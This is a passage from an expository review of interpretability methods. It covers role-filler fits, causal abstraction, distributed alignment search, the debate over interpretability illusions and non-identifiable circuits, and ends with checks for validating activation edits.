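*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts with several facts about each person, such as a city of birth and a city of residence. In Llama 3 8B, the cities' activations formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person's position in the text and another for the relation. Moving a city's activation away from its cell in the grid made the model less likely to give that city as the answer. The researchers numbered the relations by order of mention, but relations with similar meanings also had similar activations, so the second direction doesn't purely represent order. The study did not examine how the grid interacts with other mechanisms.

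### Consequences for role-filler fits

None of these studies fits a TPR, so they neither confirm nor refute the fits described earlier. But each mechanism suggests a different role for "tea" in "Tim loves tea". Under the positional mechanism, its role is "fourth". Under the lexical mechanism, its role is "paired with Tim", which resembles the predecessor scheme for noun lists. Under the reflexive mechanism, its role must identify the answer word itself.

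A scheme that gives each element only one of these roles can't express the mixture. Combined roles such as "fourth and paired with Tim" could, but 20 positions and 50 names would require 1,000 roles. Combined roles could also fit pure order or pure pairing, so a good score would not show that the model uses both, or in what proportion.

The proportions also depend on the queried item. The same list can lead to a mainly lexical answer for one item and a mainly reflexive answer for another. A fit to the list's activations describes only what the model has stored, so even a perfect fit could not be used to determine which part the model will use for a given question.

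Even a successful edit can leave this open, as when Zhang and McCoy used patching to change the answer about who will see the student from "actor" to "linguist". If the vector is copied from the last token before the model has retrieved the answer, an order label or a search for the student's partner would still lead to "actor", and a pointer to "linguist" would find nothing. After retrieval, the vector already contains "linguist". A successful patch at the last token therefore shows that the model has retrieved the answer, but neither the patch nor fitted vectors that reproduce it show how.

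In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a related gap between stored and used information. They gave Qwen3 32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes to read their traits from the activations at full stops. The activations at a full stop in one character's description also encoded the previous character's trait, in a largely separate set of directions. The model used this second copy to determine who came after whom, but not to answer questions such as "What is the tall entity's name?", although the copy contained the necessary information. A TPR with roles for both the current and the previous character might fit these activations very well, even though the previous-character role would be irrelevant to how the model answers such questions.

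McCoy and colleagues found that fits to GPT-OSS's activations were better with several role-filler pairs per token than with one. This suggests that the extra pairs are present in the activations, though the model may use them for some questions and not others.

Most of the TPR fits also cover short structures, such as lists of up to six letters or five nouns. In longer lists, the middle places may become hard to tell apart. If so, the fitted pair vectors for one noun in the tenth and eleventh places should be much closer together than those for the first and second. A researcher could check this by fitting lists of 20 groups with order roles, partner roles and combined roles. The researcher could then use the fitted vectors to make edits for which order and pairing predict different answers.

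## When a successful intervention misleads

Most of the evidence that networks use role-filler structure comes from changing part of an activation, as in constituent surgery on the SCAN network, and finding that the output changes as predicted. Such a result is stronger evidence than a decomposition's close fit to the activations. But researchers have also found successful edits in parts of a network that don't seem to contribute to the task, and even in networks with random weights.

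### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a simple algorithm to describe a complicated network correctly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses it to describe many methods of studying networks, including activation patching and sparse autoencoders, in the same terms. The theory treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. The algorithm describes the network correctly if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

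Suppose a network reads four symbols. It should answer "yes" if the first two symbols match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm for this task computes a variable L, which records whether the first two symbols are equal, and a variable R for the last two. It then answers "yes" if L and R are equal.

| Run | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | equal | different | no |
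| D E F F | different | equal | no |
| A A B C with L from D E F F | different | different | yes |

If the network uses this algorithm, some part of it stores L. Copying that part from the run on D E F F into the run on A A B C should change the answer to "yes". This is a demanding prediction because the network answers "no" to both inputs. Researchers call this kind of edit an *interchange intervention*. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of these edits after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

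Constituent surgery fits the same framework. The algorithm has one variable for each role, and the variable's value is the filler. Replacing the last letter of a list changes one variable, and the pair vectors specify the corresponding change to the activation.

### Distributed alignment search

A network rarely stores a variable in its own neuron. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method from Atticus Geiger and others, therefore looks for new coordinates in which the variables are separate.

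1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates for each variable.
2. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the layer's activations, which preserves all distances between them.
3. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies one variable's coordinates from the second run into the first.
4. The inverse matrix restores the original coordinates, and the network computes its output from the edited activation.
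5. Training adjusts the matrix, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's answers as often as possible.
6. The researcher measures interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

Step 5 makes DAS efficient but also risky, because training rewards any coordinates that change the output in the right way, whether or not the network normally uses them.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a successful intervention can mislead. Two neurons are enough to show the problem. The first neuron is 2 for sentences of type A and −2 for sentences of type B, but no later part of the network uses it. The second neuron is 0 for every sentence, but later parts do use it, and a positive value would push the output towards the answer for type A. In normal operation, neither neuron affects the answer.

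A patch along a direction v, a vector of length 1, changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

patched = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Here a is the activation (2, 0) for type A, and b is the activation (−2, 0) for type B, which receives the patch.

| What the patch replaces | Change | Patched activation | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | None |
| Second neuron | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | None |
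| Both neurons | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | None |
| Diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | Towards A |

The diagonal patch works because the first neuron's value differs between the sentences and the second neuron affects the output. The patch gives the second neuron a value of 2, which no sentence does, so it activates a *dormant* pathway, one that could affect the output but normally doesn't. A researcher who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that the network stores the sentence type along the diagonal.

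Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. After "When Mary and John went shopping, John handed some milk to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". Kevin Wang and others had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use it to select the other name. The MLP in layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute little.

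They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and one in the *residual stream*, the running sum of all the layers' outputs at a token. The table's first score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A score above 100% means the preference reverses on average.

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
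| MLP, one direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, one direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The "ignored part" of the MLP direction is the part that can't affect the MLP's output. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect. In the residual stream, the ignored part is what three of the later heads do not read. Removing the ignored part eliminates most of the patch's effect in the MLP but little of it in the residual stream, as expected if only the MLP patch relied on a dormant pathway.

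The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the effect of the patch to the real layer's output. This patch reduced the preference more than the original one did, although random weights contain no learned information about names.

### Is it really an illusion?

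Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object to this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They use another toy network by Makelov and colleagues, which turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output equals x. Patching along the diagonal of the first two entries has exactly the same effect as patching the third entry, which seems to carry the signal. If x is 1 and the diagonal patch comes from a run with x = 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

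Wu and colleagues apply the test from the GPT-2 experiment to the third entry. After they remove the ignored part of this direction, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the direction that was supposed to be genuine.

Removing the ignored part also shortens the direction, and the result depends on whether its length is then restored. Wu and colleagues note that the code of Makelov and colleagues restores it, but they don't restore it in their own calculation. They expect restoring it to strengthen their objection, but the output then returns to 5, as it does for the supposedly illusory diagonal. The test therefore rejects both directions in one version and accepts both in the other, so it can't distinguish them in this network.

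Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. Rotating the coordinates of its activation gives the diagonal the role of the third entry, so the toy network is itself non-identifiable. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x − x + x, where either positive x could be the one that reaches the output. The case against the MLP direction in GPT-2 is stronger, because a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components of the model.

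The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection in their paper, arguing that several components usually share a task, so patching one of them can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

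A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, is less convincing. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such a direction may just insert that one answer, as Wu and colleagues object.

The result with random weights is the best evidence for the illusion, and it does not depend on the disputed test. If DAS finds an effective direction regardless of what the layer has learned, its success is weak evidence about the layer's contribution. Both groups agree that the residual stream carries the position of the name. Wu and colleagues measured an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

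### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses an orthogonal matrix, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can take any form, as long as it is reversible. They proved that it can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

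- One can number the possible inputs, as with finite texts.
- Different inputs always give different activations.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

If a network's activation differs for every input, the activation identifies the input. A flexible enough map can therefore recover the input from the activation, calculate any variable of any algorithm, and write the result into new coordinates. When an edit creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, the map can translate it into an activation that produces the required output. The intervention then succeeds because of computation in the map, which the researcher attributes to the network.

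Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds such maps in practice, comparing orthogonal matrices with more flexible maps built from reversible neural networks. With orthogonal maps, a small network trained on the equality task matched the algorithm with L and R much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones. This drop disappeared with the flexible maps, so it may not mean that the network had finished using the two variables by the third layer. The most flexible map still had an interchange accuracy above 80% in an untrained copy of the network.

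They also used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing between two names. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the flexible maps still matched both to an algorithm that solves it. Interchange accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size.

These new test sentences reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and an orthogonal map worked reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a real regularity from a solution the map itself had learned for familiar names.

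A linear map is not a complete safeguard, since the diagonal patch is linear too. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps can connect unrelated features to imitate a variable. In one of its examples, a more expressive map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The network could still have the real variable alongside such an imitation, perhaps in a non-linear form.

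### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Ambiguity can also arise from sources other than flexible maps. In their study of identifiability, Méloux and colleagues examined a network with only two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The formulas "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" both compute XOR, but they have different intermediate steps.

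The researchers first listed every *circuit*, a part of the network that might do the whole job by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that stored each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

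Larger networks made the problem worse. When the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

XOR has only four input combinations and one yes-or-no output, so there are few ways to detect a wrong explanation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is encouraging for constituent surgery on list-reversing networks, where the decoder must produce a whole sequence of letters correctly.

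Recent studies of larger models find similar ambiguity, though not always about the algorithm. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The proof relies on there being so many possible circuits that some give nearly the same sum. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that structurally different circuits carried out identical functions, so only the location was ambiguous. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

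### What constituent surgery avoids

Constituent surgery avoids some of these problems because DISCOVER is trained to reproduce activations and never uses the network's output. In the two-neuron example, a fit would learn that the two sentence types differ by (4, 0). Surgery would change (−2, 0) to (2, 0), and the output would correctly stay the same. The fit could not learn the diagonal, because the second neuron never varies in real activations.

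The fit also cannot look up whole inputs, because it must build every activation from a limited set of pair vectors and one constant. ROLE has more freedom because its LSTM reads the whole command before assigning roles, but it too learns from activations and not from the decoder's answers.

This protection is weaker for edits that change which roles have fillers. If the data always contain two adjectives or none, equally good fits disagree about the result of moving one adjective, and the disagreement might lie along a dormant direction. The GPT-OSS fits by McCoy and colleagues avoid this problem because their modifiers are optional.

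Using a newly trained decoder also weakens the protection. The decoders for the two hand-built encoders learned to decode even random, frozen codes, so edits at the full stop might succeed even in an untrained language model if a new decoder decodes the result. Edits decoded by the network's own trained decoder do not have this weakness.

### Edited vectors that no input produces

Even a good fit can produce unnatural activations. Suppose an encoder represents a list of two letters, each A or B, by their numbers (1 or 2) and adds a third entry, which is 1 if the letters are equal and 0 otherwise. AB is encoded as (1, 2, 0) and BB as (2, 2, 1). The best additive fit predicts 0.5 for the third entry of all four possible lists, which the encoder never produces, because neither letter alone determines whether they match.

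Changing AB to BB by surgery adds (1, 0, 0) and gives (2, 2, 0), a vector that no list produces. A decoder that reads only the first two entries will still output BB, so a successful edit doesn't show that the edited vector is realistic. A decoder that also relies on the third entry may fail even though both letter entries are correct, so a failed edit isn't clear evidence against the fitted roles.

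The edited vector differs from the real vector for the new input by e(old) − e(new), where e is the part of an activation that the fit misses. In Zhang and McCoy's fit to OLMo 2, e made up 36% of the variation. If e(old) and e(new) were unrelated, an edited vector would typically be 0.6 times as far from the real one as two random sentence vectors are from each other. The distance is probably smaller when only one noun is replaced, but it is easy to measure. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce activations unlike the network's natural ones.

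Replacing one element is a weak test of roles. If C is replaced with D in the list W X C, and the edited activations encode only that D is present and C is absent, the decoder can still put D in the right place because W and X occupy the other two. Swapping W and C is a stronger test because the letters stay the same and only their roles change. But even a successful swap can be consistent with several role schemes, such as right-to-left roles and a bidirectional scheme that reproduces them.

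### Checks for an edit

These problems suggest several checks, most of which need no new methods.

1. *Compare the edited activation with the real one.* For most edits, one can run the network on the new input and measure the distance between the two vectors. The distance between the original and new activations provides a scale. The researcher should also check whether the edit moves the activation in directions that hardly vary across real inputs, since a small movement there could wake a dormant pathway.

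2. *Use mismatched edits as controls.* One control applies the difference between C and D in first place to a list with C in last place. If this changes the last letter to D as reliably as the correct edit does, the success doesn't depend on the fitted role. Random vectors of the same length test whether any disturbance of that size would change the output.

3. *Repeat the procedure on an untrained network.* This is most important when a new decoder reads the edited vector. The researcher should train a new decoder and a new fit for the untrained network too. If the edits work equally well, they reveal nothing about what the original network learned.

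4. *Edit with pairs that the fit has never seen.* McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs to test whole fitted vectors, and one can use the same fits for surgery. Success would show that the edit relies on a regularity across pairs, much as new names did for Sutter and colleagues.

5. *Ask for more than one output.* After swapping two people in a sentence, a researcher can ask who helped, who received help and whose name came first. An explanation that passes all three tests has fewer rivals than one that passes a single test.

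6. *Choose inputs on which rival schemes disagree.* The researcher should calculate the edit under each scheme and concentrate on cases where the predicted outputs differ. The positional account of entity tracking passed swaps with two pairs, and its weakness appeared only in longer lists and in edits for which other mechanisms predicted different answers.
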